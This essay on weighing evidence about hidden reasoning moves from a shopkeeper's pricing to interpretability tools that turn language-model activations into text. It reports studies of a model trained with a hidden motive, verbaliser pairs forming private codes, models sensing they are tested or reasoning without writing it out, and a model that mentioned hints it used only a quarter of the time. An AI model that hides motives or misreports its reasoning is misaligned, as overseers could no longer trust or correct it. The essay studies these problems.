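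Past prices can't rule out a common cause. The wholesaler may have suggested $35 for the bowl, and the rival may have added a dollar. To test this, the economist could give the owner a catalogue of new items, list a random rival's price for each one, and ask what she would charge. If her prices follow the random numbers, the rival's prices must be influencing her. This is the best way to identify a cause, though she may price more carefully in her own shop, where a mistake costs money. The experiment also doesn't show what she does between reading the rival's price and writing her own.

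A record made at the time can fill in some of this. If she scribbled "41 across rd" on the vase's invoice, she evidently knew the rival's price and thought it worth writing down. Nothing she has since forgotten or embellished changes the note. But it doesn't prove that the figure changed her price, and some records, like a magistrate's written reasons, are also approved accounts. Notes she never expected anyone to see are better evidence, but there may not be many.

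Her assistant can help test whether she has inside knowledge, and he might also have noticed habits that she hasn't, such as always looking out of the window before she writes a price tag. But if he has often heard her tell customers that she doubles the cost, his agreement may be no stronger evidence than the twentieth seller's. The economist should question him separately and ask him to predict her next ten prices as well as describe her method.

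None of this evidence comes from inside her head, and no brain scan can yet show what rule a person uses to set prices. Researchers can at least try to find a chatbot's rule by examining its internal computations.

### When words and behaviour conflict

The bowl's price conflicts with what the owner said. If the economist began with even odds between the two rules, her statement that she doubles the cost moves them to 1.5 to 1 in favour of doubling. The price then divides those odds by 45, which leaves 1 to 30, or about 3 percent. Her behaviour outweighs her statement here because it has the larger ratio, but actions don't always count for more than words. If a supplier's contract had fixed the price at $35, the economist could learn nothing about her rule from the tag, and her account would be the only evidence left.

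Before deciding that she was wrong, he should check that her answer and the price tag are about the same thing. She may have been describing goods that her rival doesn't stock, or how she set prices before the rival opened. He could show her the bowl and ask how she priced it, without mentioning the rival. If she says "Oh, they have that one across the road," her first answer was incomplete, but she can correct it. If she insists that she doubled the cost, the tag price is evidence against her, but he still can't tell whether she is hiding the real reason or doesn't know it.

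He can also write down what each rule predicts for her next delivery and wait. This matters most if he thought of the rival rule only after seeing the bowl, because if he devised the rule to fit the bowl's price, the fit is little evidence that the rule is right.

### Turning a model's activity into text

Researchers can record what happens inside a language model, but the recording is a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each layer and each word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns these numbers into English. It uses two more copies of the model:

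1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

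The descriptions have produced some good leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the replies in the original language.

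Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another test, in which automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without it.

 

Finding a motive is therefore informative, but failing to find one is almost no evidence that it's absent. If an auditor misses a real motive about 86 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.86. That lowers a 50 percent probability that the motive exists to about 46 percent.

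The descriptions also contain made-up details. One claimed that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for other evidence before trusting them.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

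A high score doesn't establish that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description in two parts. The first links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. If so, the score would be just as high with a second part claiming that the model was guessing the reader's social class. The score would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim about softening bad news, which is the part that explains a decision.

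The score carries a little information about whether claims are true. Fraser-Taliente's group deleted single claims about the text a model was reading, and deleting true ones hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the pattern was noisy, and they didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a publicly available verbaliser for a Qwen model and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be present only 28 percent of the time. Even so, the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the general subject of the text, and a description can get that right while getting the details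 wrong.

The verbaliser and reconstructor also train together, so they can develop private codes. In simulations where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, this happened in all five standard runs. The verbaliser produced false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret, while a reconstructor trained separately made little use of them. Fraser-Taliente's group looked for such codes in their own tool by paraphrasing its descriptions and found little sign of them.

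Agreement between the verbaliser and the model it describes may also be weak evidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the two start as the same model and therefore share its expectations. When Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, as people usually do. A verbaliser built from Claude might describe Claude's activity the same way for the same reason, and a researcher could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

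Repetition is better evidence for a claim when errors vary from one description to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. An invented detail, such as a white jacket, will probably not appear again at the next word, but a mistaken assumption that the verbaliser learned in training might appear at every word.

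### From a suggestion to a test

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it. A dream, an executive's remark or a verbaliser's description can suggest a good hypothesis without being good evidence for it. In the Russian case, the description suggested that something had taught the model to misjudge its users, and the evidence was the faulty training data.

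A test must be able to produce evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced its answer, Austin, through an internal pattern for Texas. When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the original pattern had not represented the state, the researchers would have had no reason to expect that answer.

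Fraser-Taliente's group similarly tested a description suggesting that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is good evidence that the activity influences the rhyme, and it came from changing the model rather than from the reconstruction score.

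Some tests distinguish the wrong hypotheses. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations from users who had let the company train on them. The sign is therefore more than 26 times as likely on a benchmark problem as in one of those conversations. But the activity might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial, without any belief about being tested. Benchmark problems would produce the sign in either case, so the comparison does little to show whether the model believes it is being tested. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the signs, but both hypotheses predict that too. It would be more informative to check for the sign in a natural-looking conversation that the model had some other reason to think was a test.

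Researchers are trying to make the descriptions easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the text behind an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it, so a person can inspect the reconstructed text. Dingeto trained a small model to keep chosen facts readable by a simple outside program. The program scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the training. But researchers have to choose the facts in advance, which is difficult when they are looking for a motive nobody suspects.

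These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that turn internal activity into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

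### Measuring the ratio for an AI system

The economist had to guess how often sellers who don't use full cost would claim to use it. A researcher studying a chatbot can often measure such rates. In the hint test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time. If it also mentioned 1 percent of the hints that made no difference to its answer, a mention would have a likelihood ratio of 25, while silence would lower a 50 percent probability that it had used the hint only to about 43 percent. The researcher would have to measure the second rate too, because if a model comments on every hint, its comments don't show which ones it used.

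She can't rerun the gift-shop owner like this, or replace the owner's idea of Texas with California.

Rerunning a model doesn't produce independent evidence. If a chatbot says twenty times that it doubled the cost, the repetition may show only that its training made this a likely thing to say. The same report from twenty different chatbots would be somewhat better evidence, but many of them learned from similar text and from people who rewarded similar answers, so their agreement may also come from their training.

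A ratio can also go out of date. A developer can change how a model explains itself in one round of training, whereas a shopkeeper picks up her trade's approved reasons over years. If the developer rewards explanations that mention no hints, the model will mention hints less often, whether or not they still affect its answers. The researcher then has to measure both rates again before relying on the new version's reports.

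*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests that a reader use the error rate on claims she can check as a starting point for claims she can't. If a fifth of a verbaliser's statements about the text are false, she should assume that at least a fifth of its statements about the model's reasoning are false too. This is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough, because the verbaliser learned to write its descriptions from summaries of text, and nobody had a correct account of the model's reasoning to train it on.
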